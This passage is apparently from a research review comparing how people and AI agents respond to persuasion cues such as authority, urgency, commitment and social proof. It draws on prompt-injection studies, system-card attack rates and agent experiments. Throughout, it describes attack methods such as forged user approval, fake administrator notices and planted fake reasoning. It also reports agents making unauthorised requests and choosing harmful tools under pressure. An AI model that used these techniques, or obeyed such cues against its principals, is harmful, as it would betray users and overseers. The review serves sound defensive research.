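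These figures don't refute OpenAI's account, because Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The business email in OpenAI's example contains no such order, so the search would probably have missed it. The study does support OpenAI's view that bare commands now work badly. In 5,200 trials on 13 models summarising web pages, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models given pages as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received the page's structure.

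### Agents that mislead other agents

Deployed agents increasingly deal with other agents, which may be working for an attacker. The evidence on this so far comes from simulations. Alongside the commitment test, Boots tested defences for the agents that prepared briefings. The recipient could see all the agents' identities, which were genuine. One defence also showed it the source of each claim, and its rate of unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.25%. Perhaps it treated good documentation as permission to release the report.

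Telling the agents to check both the evidence and the user's permission, and giving them the results of checks on the evidence, cut the rate to 15%. The experiment changed the instructions and the information together, so it can't show which one helped. A separate program blocked every action the user had not approved, which is the kind of limit OpenAI recommends.

A follow-up, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), examined social proof. An agent saw three reports, from either one publisher or several, that relied on the same unsupported claim. It wrongly marked claims as verified 75.0% of the time with one publisher and 78.3% with several, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between different sources made a search agent much more likely to recommend a false product.

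The two results may not conflict. The agent in the briefing experiment was already wrong three-quarters of the time, so extra publishers had little room to increase its error rate. It also ran on the same small model as before, which may not have distinguished one publisher from several. When the notice correcting the original claim identified the later reports that depended on it, agents repaired 36 of 63 reports, compared with 16 of 63 after an ordinary correction.

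### Results in system cards

Developers test for prompt injection before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat reported that the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

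If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 79% of attacks would have succeeded within eight attempts. The actual rise to 78.6% was slower, evidently because the model was much easier to attack in some situations than in others. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one situation.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 had a lower rate in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 2.6% on Mythos 5 and 5.5% on the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though with a sample that size the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

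In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so these figures do not describe its newest model.

These success rates combine attacks that use authority or deadlines with attacks that don't. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to ignore bare commands while remaining just as vulnerable to a convincing business email. The results for Opus 5 give some reason to worry about this. It was nearly immune to browser injections, but fraudsters in *Multimodal-SEA* still succeeded against it in 7.1% of attempts, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

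Resisting injections also differs from refusing a harmful request made directly. Opus 5.5 had strong results on injections, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, which were run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

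## Comparing the human and model results cue by cue

System cards report a single success rate for all attacks, so a cue-by-cue comparison of people and models has to rely on experiments. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested web agents in *When Bots Take the Bait*, which earlier comparisons of cues did not include. They built 500 browsing tasks, such as filling in a survey or applying for a job, and added a pop-up or form field that asked for something risky, such as a bank card number or permission to use the camera. Each request used one of five cues: a trusted sender, urgency, social proof, a reward, or a claim to be the next step of the task. Five agent frameworks (programs that connect a model to a browser), all running on GPT-4o, attempted the tasks.

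In the table, the figures for chat models are lifts from the 2025 and 2026 studies by Meincke and colleagues. The 2025 figures are averages over that study's two main requests. The percentages for agents are click rates from TRAP, which had no control condition.

| Principle | Best human evidence | Phishing | Chat models: lift in 2025, 2026 | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A scientist's order added 60 points; evidence on status alone is weak | First in some studies, last in another | 65.5, 10 | 24.1%; lifts of 4 and 35 points in two other tests |
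| Commitment | A small request first added 31 and 59 points in the original experiments, much less on average since | More clicks on real bank phishing | 90.3, 36 | 31.5%; lifts of 5 and 53 points in two other tests |
| Social proof | Strong when the group is present, less consistent in writing | First among 56,000 staff, last in other studies | 11.0, 19 | 31.9%; false recommendations rose with the number of sources |
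| Scarcity, including urgency | Shoppers value scarce goods more; hurried people help less | Urgency beat authority in one company; deadlines sometimes backfired | 50.5, 9 | 24.1%; urgency had the lowest average of five cues in the test by Wu and colleagues |
| Reciprocity | Gifts raised the number of donations by 17% to 75% | First among older adults; fewer clicks on real bank phishing | 8.6, 7 | 24.8% |
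| Liking | A shared birthday added 28 points | Made emails seem more legitimate in one study | 10.5, 7 | 20.9% |
| Unity | People cooperate more with their own group | Not ranked | 34.5, 22 | 18.3% |

### Authority

Authority usually raises compliance in both people and models. Wu and colleagues tested this by deleting words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages with a trusted sender and leaving the rest unchanged. Attacks then succeeded 14.3% less often on average, and 30.8% less often on the framework Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had justified complying by citing government regulations. After the word "government" was removed, it wrote that it should not disclose personal information.

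The strength of the effect is harder to compare. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues described their effects as about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. But in their 2026 study authority added 10 points, which would be unremarkable in people. In the survey by Raywood-Burke and colleagues, authority added between 6 and 45 points, depending on the email.

People and agents may differ in how they react to signs that an authority is false. When criminals impersonated a bank, people clicked less often the less the sender's address resembled the bank's name. In some of the web tasks, the page contradicted facts in the agent's instructions, for example by using a misspelt version of a bank's address. Attacks on these pages succeeded only two to three percentage points less often than those on pages with no contradiction, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests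 that openly contradicted the user's goal succeeded about 19 points less often than requests that only went further than the user had asked. So the agents seem to have paid more attention to whether a request fit the user's goal than to whether its source was genuine.

That contrast is suggestive at best because the figures combine all five cues. People also miss false senders, as the students in Butavicius's study did.

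### Urgency and scarcity

Urgency has inconsistent effects on both people and models. Among people, it raised responses to one email by 26 points and lowered responses to another by 22. On the five web frameworks, attacks using urgency succeeded between 43% and 83% of the time.

Obvious pressure seems able to give a fraud away to both people and models. *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025), a review, reports that people recognise phishing more easily when it relies on scarcity. Models in Tan's test also detected more phishing when the emails used authority and urgency. However, the same review reports that adding authority makes people worse at detecting phishing. Tan's emails combined authority with urgency, so we can't tell from them whether authority alone has that effect on models.

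The chat results loosely fit this pattern. An openly stated one-minute limit added 50.5 points on GPT-4o mini, while newer models needed a disguised countdown, which added only 9 points.

The tests on models mostly used time limits, apart from a few notices in the shopping experiments, so there is little to compare for scarcity in Cialdini's original sense. In tables of model results, "scarcity" usually means a deadline.

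### Reciprocity

Favours raised compliance in people and in both chat studies. The increases in the chat studies were among the smallest, but those studies compared a larger favour with a smaller one. The size of a favour therefore seems to affect models' compliance, as it affected Falk's donors.

Tests on agents, including TRAP, have mostly used promises of a future benefit rather than benefits given first. In Wu and colleagues' test, the "reward" pages offered prizes or benefits for completing a step. They succeeded 69.8% of the time, which put them in the middle of the five cues. A promised prize appeals to self-interest, which Cialdini deliberately left out of his principles. We can't tell from these results how agents would respond to an unsolicited gift.

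### Social proof

Social proof (claims about what others do) raised compliance in both chat studies, as it often does in people. Its effect on models varies so much between tests that it is hard to call strong or weak. It got the most clicks in TRAP, ranked fourth of five among the web frameworks at 65.2%, and was near the bottom in Geng and colleagues' test of conflicting instructions.

The human and model results are more similar when the cue is the number of people or sources. Chen's search agent was more likely to recommend a false product with three sources than with one, much as adding a third actor increased conformity in Asch's experiment. However, the small model in Boots's follow-up showed no clear effect.

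The human and model results may differ on whether a group has more influence over its own members, because newer models followed a survey of people but not one of other AIs. Perhaps models don't treat other models as their own group, or perhaps they treat people as better informed. Asch found that one dissenter nearly ended conformity. This is his most useful result for defenders, and it would be easy to test on a search agent by adding one accurate page to several false ones.

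### Commitment, liking and unity

The evidence that a cue works in the same direction on humans and models is strongest for commitment. It raised compliance in the original human experiments, in both chat studies and in Boots's test of an agent. Boots compared the same 60 situations with and without a reminder of the earlier agreement. In 32 of them, the agent requested an unauthorised release only when reminded, and the reminder never prevented a request. It raised the request rate by 43 percentage points for briefings about events and 63 for briefings about resources.

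These effects are much larger than the small average effect that later reviews found in people. An unrelated first request made householders and customer-service agents more compliant, but Jordan's harmless first question made chat models less compliant. This difference may be limited to some kinds of conversation.

Phishing studies provide less evidence about commitment because many leave it out. Khadka and colleagues describe a study in Saudi Arabia that found commitment, liking, authority and scarcity the most effective techniques. That list includes too many of Cialdini's principles to help much in ranking them.

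Liking had a small positive effect in the chat studies, but people and models may respond to it in opposite ways. Lawson's participants trusted friendly emails more than official ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the reverse on two TRAP tasks. Korgul and colleagues also found that GPT-5 ignored an administrator's notice that fooled DeepSeek-R1, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

Unity came second in the 2026 chat study and last in TRAP. The chat cue referred to a sister and the TRAP cue to a shared team, so the results may differ because one appealed to family and the other to colleagues. The human evidence doesn't settle which appeal should work better.

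### Do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation starts by ranking the principles in each study, giving tied principles the average of their places, and then squaring the difference between each principle's two ranks.

| Principle | Rank, 2025 chat | Rank, 2026 chat | Rank, TRAP | Squared difference, 2025 and 2026 | Squared difference, 2026 and TRAP |
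|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Authority | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Scarcity | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Unity | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| Social proof | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 7 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| Total | | | | 16.5 | 43 |

Let *D* be the total of the squared differences. Let *A* and *B* measure the spread of ranks in the two studies, found by squaring each rank's distance from the average rank of 4 and adding the results. For seven principles the spread is 28 without ties and 27.5 with one tied pair. The correlation is then

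(*A* + *B* − *D*) / (2 × √(*A* × *B*)).

For the two chat studies, this gives (28 + 27.5 − 16.5) / (2 × √(28 × 27.5)), or about 0.70. For the 2026 chat study and TRAP, it gives (27.5 + 27.5 − 43) / (2 × 27.5), or about 0.22. Agreement between the 2025 chat study and TRAP is even lower, at about 0.09.

With only seven principles, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The data are compatible with either a moderately consistent order or no consistent order.

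Rounding slightly affects the correlations. The published rates for 2026 are whole percentages, which makes liking and reciprocity tie and leaves authority only one point ahead of scarcity. Depending on the true order, the correlation between the chat studies could range from 0.64 to 0.71, and the correlation with TRAP from 0.16 to 0.27.

Unity alone accounts for 25 of the 43 points of squared difference between the 2026 study and TRAP. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.68. Neither correlation is enough to conclude whether chat results are useful for predicting agents, because replacing a sister with a teammate in the unity cue might have been enough to move from one value to the other.

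The correlation of 0.70 between the chat studies is partly due to commitment, which came first in both. Among the other six principles, it drops to 0.52. Within the 2025 study, the rankings for the insult and the drug request had a correlation of only 0.75, although the model was the same.

The three studies also measure different things. The chat rankings use lift in answers to forbidden questions, while TRAP's ranking uses clicks without a control. Meincke and colleagues say they calibrated the 2025 prompts separately for each principle to avoid control rates near 0% or 100%, so the size of each lift depends partly on how they adjusted that pair of prompts. An equivalent calculation isn't possible for people, because there is no stable human ranking to compare with the models'.

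### Different models, different strongest cues

Averaging across models can produce a ranking that describes few of them. Social proof got the most clicks overall in TRAP, but Korgul and colleagues list it among the leading cues for only one of the six models, GPT-5, alongside commitment. Authority led on two others, and reciprocity led, alone or with commitment, on the remaining three.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 clicked in only 80 runs, or about 11 for each principle, so a few clicks could change which cue appears strongest.

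The web frameworks give better evidence that the order is unstable. Each framework met each cue in 100 tasks, and the order changed even though the model did not:

| Framework | Trusted sender | Urgency | Social proof | Reward | Next step of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 81% | 83% | 60% | 54% | 73% |
| Skyvern-AI | 70% | 43% | 63% | 78% | 77% |
| Agent-E | 85% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 76% |
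| SeeAct | 68% | 55% | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| LiteWebAgent | 75% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 79% |

Urgency was the strongest cue on Browser Use and the weakest on Skyvern-AI, a gap of 40 points. Frameworks give the model different instructions and present web pages differently, and either difference could explain the gap. A ranking of cues for language models, or even for GPT-4o alone, is therefore too general to guide a defence. A developer would need to test the finished agent and retest it after changing its instructions.

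### Wording compared with principle

The wording of a cue can matter more than the principle behind it. Wu and colleagues tested this on a course registration form that ended with a risky extra step. With no persuasive text, the agents took the step 55.0% of the time. They took it 78.4% of the time when a sentence presented it as part of registering for the right course, 65.0% when the sentence called it optional, and 48.4% when the sentence named the wrong course.

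All three sentences presented the step as a continuation of the task, yet their success rates differed by up to 30 percentage points. The average success rates for the five cues differed by at most 13 points.

The comparison used only one task, and the published rates are consistent with about a dozen runs per framework for each wording. With samples that small, only the best sentence clearly differed from having no sentence. Naming the wrong course also changes how well the message fits the task, not just its wording, but an attacker can get that kind of detail right or wrong while using the same principle.

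Other experiments support this. In the shopping tests, a recommendation from a named review site had much more effect than one from unnamed experts. In TRAP, liking was one of the weakest principles overall, but combining it with an order to ignore earlier instructions was one of the most effective pairings on both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pairing had only 18 runs per model, so this result needs repeating.

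Authority's effects in phishing emails vary widely, which suggests that people are sensitive to such details too. A study that uses one wording for each principle tests only that wording, however many conversations or inboxes it includes. Using many phrases for each strategy, as Geng and colleagues did, better shows whether a principle has an effect beyond its best or worst example.

### People and models facing the same material

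The shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues is the most direct comparison, because people and models chose between the same products with the same notices. About half the models responded more strongly to the notices than people did, and the rest responded less strongly, so the results don't support the claim that models are generally more gullible.

Human and agent results on phishing can be compared only loosely. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites simulations in which about 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. However, the people and the agents received different messages, and the agents' figure comes from standing instructions that the researchers had optimised to make them fail. That figure shows how badly a developer could configure an agent, but it can't be used to compare an ordinary agent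 with an employee.

Boots also notes that the size of commitment's effect on agents can't be compared with its size in people without a human comparison group. A fair test would give people and agents the same emails, with several wordings of each cue and a matched control for each, and count the same action. Even then, the agent may have no authority to consider a request that an employee could reasonably grant.

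## Explanations of why models respond to social cues

A cue can raise compliance in people and in language models for different reasons, and those reasons determine which human findings carry over to models. If a model has learned to copy how people respond to authority, then whatever weakens authority's influence on people should also weaken its influence on the model. If the model fails to distinguish a stranger's email from its user's instructions, research on obedience may be no help, and developers should work on how they mark the sources of text.

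### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Why the cue works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | In human writing such cues often come before agreement, and the model continues the pattern | Models respond even before their training as assistants, with the same exceptions as people |
| Accommodation | Training on people's preferences rewarded agreeable replies | More of this training makes models give way more, even to requests with no cue |
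| Source confusion | The model can't reliably tell who wrote a text, so a claim of authority works as permission | Claims about who is speaking matter most, and clearer marking of sources helps |
| Plausibility | The cue makes the action look appropriate in its setting | Fit with the task matters more than pressure |

One message can work in several of these ways. In their classification of injections, Damianakis and Psounis separate a text's apparent source, the reasons it gives for complying and the situation it describes, each of which an attacker can change. A fake notice from an administrator may change all three, so we can't tell from its success rate alone which change mattered.

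### Imitation of human text

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, then train it to behave as an assistant. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most plausible explanation starts with the human writing. People in those texts defer to experts, return favours and treat their own group more leniently than strangers. A model could learn these patterns along with the language.

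The most direct test of why models respond to social cues would compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If the base model already responded to authority, that response would have to come from the text it was trained on. Meincke and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their results can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of later training.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, offer indirect evidence. They gave models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write at least 300 words and to write fewer than 50. In one version, the instruction that should win was in the system message, where developers put their standing instructions, and its rival was in the user's message. In three other versions, both instructions were in the user's message. The researchers attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature*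 and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. Among replies that satisfied exactly one instruction, they calculated how often it was the one with the higher standing:

| Model | System message over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
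| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers infer that models learn social hierarchies from human text, and that these hierarchies influence models more than the roles developers add later. But they tested no base models, and their figures for authority are weaker evidence than they appear. Because the researchers swapped which instruction came from the chief executive, a model that ignored job titles would follow the chief executive about 50% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Qwen hardly responded to rank, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the chief executive. Only the majority had a clear advantage on all three models.

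If models respond to social cues because they imitate people, they should also resist those cues when people do. The evidence for this is mixed. Models, like people, seem to resist some tactics once they notice them. But a harmless first request made chat models less compliant in Jordan's experiment, whereas an unrelated petition made householders more compliant. The imitation explanation is also hard to refute, because a model that resists a cue could be imitating the many people in human writing who resist persuasion. To make the explanation testable, a researcher would have to count how often a cue comes before agreement in the training text and use that to predict the size of the cue's effect.

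### Training on human preferences

Developers commonly turn a base model into an assistant by asking people to compare its replies and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Meincke and colleagues suggest that people reward replies that feel polite and cooperative, and that this inadvertently trains the model to give in to social pressure. Anthropic suspected a similar cause when the shop agent kept granting discounts.

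This explains a general tendency to comply better than it explains the effect of any particular cue. A model that complies too readily should also comply with the control prompt, so adding a cue may not raise its compliance much. In the email test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, for instance, Llama replied to about half of the emails that did not claim permission.

Developers can also use preferences to teach resistance, but the results are hard to predict. The version of Llama that did worse in that test had been trained on preferences for ignoring injected instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it may have learned to ignore only typical injections. It may also have learned never to act on outside text, which this agent's instructions sometimes allowed. In another test, with 4,300 injections from a public competition, neither version sent an email. But when asked to report suspicious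 messages, the ordinary version flagged 89.8% of the injections and the specially trained one only 54.6%.

None of this shows whether rewarding agreeable replies increases lift. A researcher could test that by training copies of one base model on different sets of preferences, only some of which favour agreeable replies, and then giving each copy the same cues and matched controls.

### Confusion about who is speaking

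AI companies rank the sources of a model's input by authority. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, while web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. A model should therefore not treat an official notice on a web page as an order. The ranking fails if the model infers the source of a text from how it sounds.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent the source of a text. They took passages of ordinary web text and labelled each one in turn as coming from the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning and other sources. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because every label was applied to the same passages, the probe could learn only how the labels changed that activity.

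Next they labelled real user messages as tool output, and found that how the messages were written affected the probes' estimates more than the label did. On four open models, the probes still put the probability that the text came from the user at 76% to 88% on average, and never put the probability that it came from a tool above 20%.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarising a web page encountered the same planted command to send out a private file, introduced in one of 212 ways. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. Introductions that simply stated the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on this measure.

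The introductions may also have affected compliance in other ways, such as by making the command clearer. But the relationship held after the researchers accounted for whom each introduction named as the speaker, which makes it harder to dismiss. It would explain why forged user approval worked so well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks. It is less useful for explaining the influence of a chief executive or a product reviewer, because neither claims to be the user.

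Some evidence suggests that models process social rank separately from whether an instruction comes from the system or the user. Siqi Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025) expanded the conflicting instructions from *Control Illusion* to 120,000 prompts and trained probes to predict which instruction a small Llama model would obey. The internal patterns for the chief executive, the journal and the majority resembled one another but were distinct from the pattern for conflicts between system and user. If a job title worked by making an instruction look like a system message, we would expect the patterns to overlap.

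In those social conflicts, both instructions came from the user, so a title or a majority can influence a model even when both instructions have the same source. The user also made every request openly in the chat experiments by Meincke and colleagues, so source confusion can't have produced the increases in compliance there. It may still add to the effect of a cue in planted text.

### Teaching models whose instructions come first

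If confusion is part of the problem, clearer marking should help. In an earlier version of *Control Illusion* (2025), the researchers told models which of two conflicting instructions had priority, and in some prompts they also labelled the instructions by number. These are the shares of replies that followed only the instruction with priority:

| Model | System message alone | Priority stated | Priority stated and instructions labelled |
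|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 36.6% | 71.4% |

The models could evidently follow a ranking once they could tell which instruction was which. Numbered labels alone are not a defence, because an attacker can write them too.

Training models to respect the ranking produced smaller gains. A small Llama model trained on four kinds of conflict and tested on two others improved on some kinds, but not consistently. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, did best of the six models tested. When either model pointed out a conflict, it almost never followed the lower-ranked instruction, but GPT-4o pointed out only 12.0% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini only 2.2%.

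Those are 2024 models, and newer ones resist injection far better. Ye and colleagues argue that models have improved by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising who is speaking, so a new kind of attack can still succeed. Their probes show that models do confuse who is speaking, but they didn't track this confusion across model generations, which would test their argument. The gap between Claude Opus 5's results on browser injections and on fraud is loosely consistent with their view.

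### Plausibility and pressure

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. Under this test, an attacker can succeed by supplying a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

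A false claim of approval makes the agent think it has permission to reply. A story about an important client who has been waiting since Monday gives no such permission, but it makes a reply seem to serve the user's interests. Under Cialdini's principles, the first cue would count as authority and the second as something like urgency, but here both work by giving the agent a reason to think that replying is right.

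In the paired emails, the user's own instruction mattered far more than the cue. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama replied to about half of the emails, and adding a claim of permission raised that by about four percentage points. When the user had asked for replies, Llama replied to over 97% with or without the claim. Two programs built to detect injections could hardly distinguish the two versions of the email, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Both versions used ordinary wording, and the programs had no access to what the user had authorised.

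Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this account to argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, and the agent can't check. An agent that always accepts such claims will give refunds to liars, while one that always rejects them will also block refunds that the head really did approve. The argument depends on the agent having no further evidence. An agent that can ask the head of department can avoid both errors with some delay, although the agents in SEA seldom made such checks.

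Pressure can still have a large effect. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The researchers warned the agents not to use the harmful tool and made the safe one fail every time. They then sent up to twelve messages that steadily increased one of six kinds of pressure, such as time, money or the agent's survival. Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on the researchers' measure.

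But these results don't isolate the effect of deadlines. Later messages came from more senior people, so authority rose along with the pressure, and by then the safe tool had usually failed several times. Giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name also raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same. That favours plausibility as an explanation, because an action is easier to take when it sounds routine.

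Recording how agents justify breaking a rule might help explain why they respond to pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) grades their reasoning on a scale. An agent near the middle looks for an exception, while one at the top decides that saving the user from financial ruin matters more than the policy. If pressure mainly moved agents towards the top, it would be working by giving them reasons to break the rule. But the scale relies on written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the action.

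In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, the plausibility of an argument barely affected whether it succeeded. They planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for a harmful request. Absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote the text in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The model seems to have accepted the conclusion because it mistook the text for its own reasoning. An agent that is convinced by a stranger's story makes a different mistake, which would need a different defence.

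### Does a deadline hurry a model?

A model's training might lead it to reason less or choose differently when a message includes a deadline, even though the deadline doesn't reduce the time it has to reason.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) separated these possibilities in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Two agents, playing a manager and a job candidate, had four to six minutes to negotiate a contract. In some negotiations, the agents were told the time limit only at the start, while in others they saw the remaining time before every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model then used in ChatGPT, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. The amount of reasoning hardly changed, averaging 65 tokens per turn without the countdown and 67 with it. The offers were about as good in both conditions, but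 the agents accepted them more often with the countdown.

A deadline can change a model's decision without shortening its reasoning. A vague reminder to act with urgency produced even more deals than the exact countdown, although it gave no information about the time left. The models therefore seem to have responded to the urgent language rather than to the time remaining. But accepting a decent offer before time runs out is sensible, so the experiment doesn't show that urgency makes agents reckless. The effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten model configurations tested.

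In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 test questions, with and without a sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. The sentence shortened the output by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and tended to improve on the third. By contrast, people in the email experiment by Jones and colleagues made more errors when asked to answer quickly.

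In a second experiment, an agent had to find a bomb on a grid, and the bomb's countdown ran faster the more the agent wrote. Two of the four models wrote less as time ran out, and a third was brief throughout. Models can therefore shorten their reasoning when they know that it uses up time, but a deadline in a phishing email doesn't give them that information.

Neither team asked for an unsafe action, and Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. A more direct test would put a deadline in a fraudulent payment request and record whether the agent reasons for less time or skips a check it would otherwise make. If it reasons just as long and still pays, it probably treated the deadline as a reason to act.

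### Can a model owe a favour?

Regan's students seemed to feel obliged to repay someone who had given them a Coke. To behave similarly, a model would need some record of who helped it and a tendency to treat that person better afterwards, but it wouldn't need to feel anything.

Within a conversation, a model's record of earlier exchanges is the text itself. An agent has a record of previous conversations only if its developer provides a memory. In the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, the favour and the request came in the same message, so the test didn't require any memory. The small increase in compliance from reciprocity therefore doesn't show whether a model treats someone differently because of their earlier interactions.

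Jordan's experiment with large requests comes closer to a real exchange, because the user asked for less after the model refused. Where compliance rose, the models may have been reciprocating the user's concession. But they may instead have complied because the second request seemed mild compared with the first. Cialdini's team controlled for this possibility in people.

A better test of whether agents have a counterpart to felt debt would have one party give an agent something that actually helps with its task. Later, either that party or a stranger would ask for the same improper favour. If the help made the agent more likely to comply only when the helper asked, and this effect disappeared when the researcher erased the agent's memory, the agent would be doing something that functions like repaying a debt.

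Memory of earlier interactions may also protect an agent from manipulation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests beyond their authority when they had no earlier interactions from which to judge what the user normally allows. A shared history can make a person feel indebted to an acquaintance, but it could help an agent notice that a request is out of character.

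### Do models conform to other models?

People sometimes treat a group's answers as evidence, which is called informational influence, and a model could do the same. The strong effect of the majority in *Control Illusion* fits this explanation, as does the response of Chen's search agent to agreement between sources. Neither result shows that the models were unsure beforehand.

Zeng's analysis offers limited evidence of how a majority sways a model. It measured how far each of two conflicting instructions pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. When the instructions pushed in opposite directions, the majority's prevailed about 72% of the time. In conflicts between system and user, the system message prevailed about 11% of the time, although opposing pushes were more common in these conflicts. The model could apparently register the conflict and still fail to favour the system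 message. These figures come from one small model and cover only the first word of its replies.

Most of this evidence concerns claims about what others think. The chat results conflict on claims about what other models do. An experiment closer to Asch's would show a model several other models giving the same wrong answer before it gave its own. The researcher would first ask the model each question many times without showing it the other answers, to measure how reliably it answers correctly. If the model switched mainly on questions it often got wrong, it would be using the others' answers as evidence, as unsure people do.

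If a model switched to other speakers' wrong answer even on questions it always got right alone, doubt could not be the reason. This would not establish fear of embarrassment, because the model may repeat an answer just because it keeps appearing in the prompt. To test for this, a researcher could show the same wrong answers as a list with no speakers attached. The researcher could also tell the model that nobody else will see its reply. People conform less in private, and a model that did the same would have at least a functional counterpart to the wish to fit in.

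### Is the behaviour "parahuman"?

Meincke and colleagues call models' susceptibility "parahuman", meaning that it mirrors human compliance although, in their view, models lack subjective experience or understanding. Their main evidence is that every principle raised compliance in models from three companies. They report that this held even when the models reasoned before answering, and conclude that the tendency lies deeper than explicit reasoning. They call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical" and want social scientists to help map it.

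The consistency of the effects across companies is hard to attribute to a quirk of one product, and research on people correctly predicted their direction. The comparison with people has already been a useful source of hypotheses, since nobody looking only at the software's design would have thought to test a claim to be the model's sister.

Cialdini's taxonomy is much weaker as an explanation, because it can group different mechanisms under one label. It would classify both a change in a householder's self-image and a model's continuation of a pattern as commitment. The effect persists when models reason, but that doesn't settle why it occurs, because a model that has misjudged who is speaking or what is appropriate will reason carefully from a false premise.

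The contrast between sociological and technical causes is also overstated. Ye and colleagues predicted an agent's failures from its internal activity before it wrote anything, and found a fault in how models process labels. A persuasive email can exploit both that fault and a learned tendency to defer. Meincke and colleagues suggest that users might get better work from a model by encouraging it as a good manager would. But when several of the same researchers tested tips and threats on hard questions, overall accuracy barely changed.

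Testing models under conditions that reverse a cue's effect in people would give stronger evidence that both respond to the cue for the same reason. In Baron's experiment, a prize for accuracy made people conform less on an easy task and more on a hard one. A model that just repeated the most frequent answer would be unlikely to show that reversal. But models' training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments, and a model could match the set-up to one of them and reproduce the published result. The test would therefore need a human finding published after the model's training ended.
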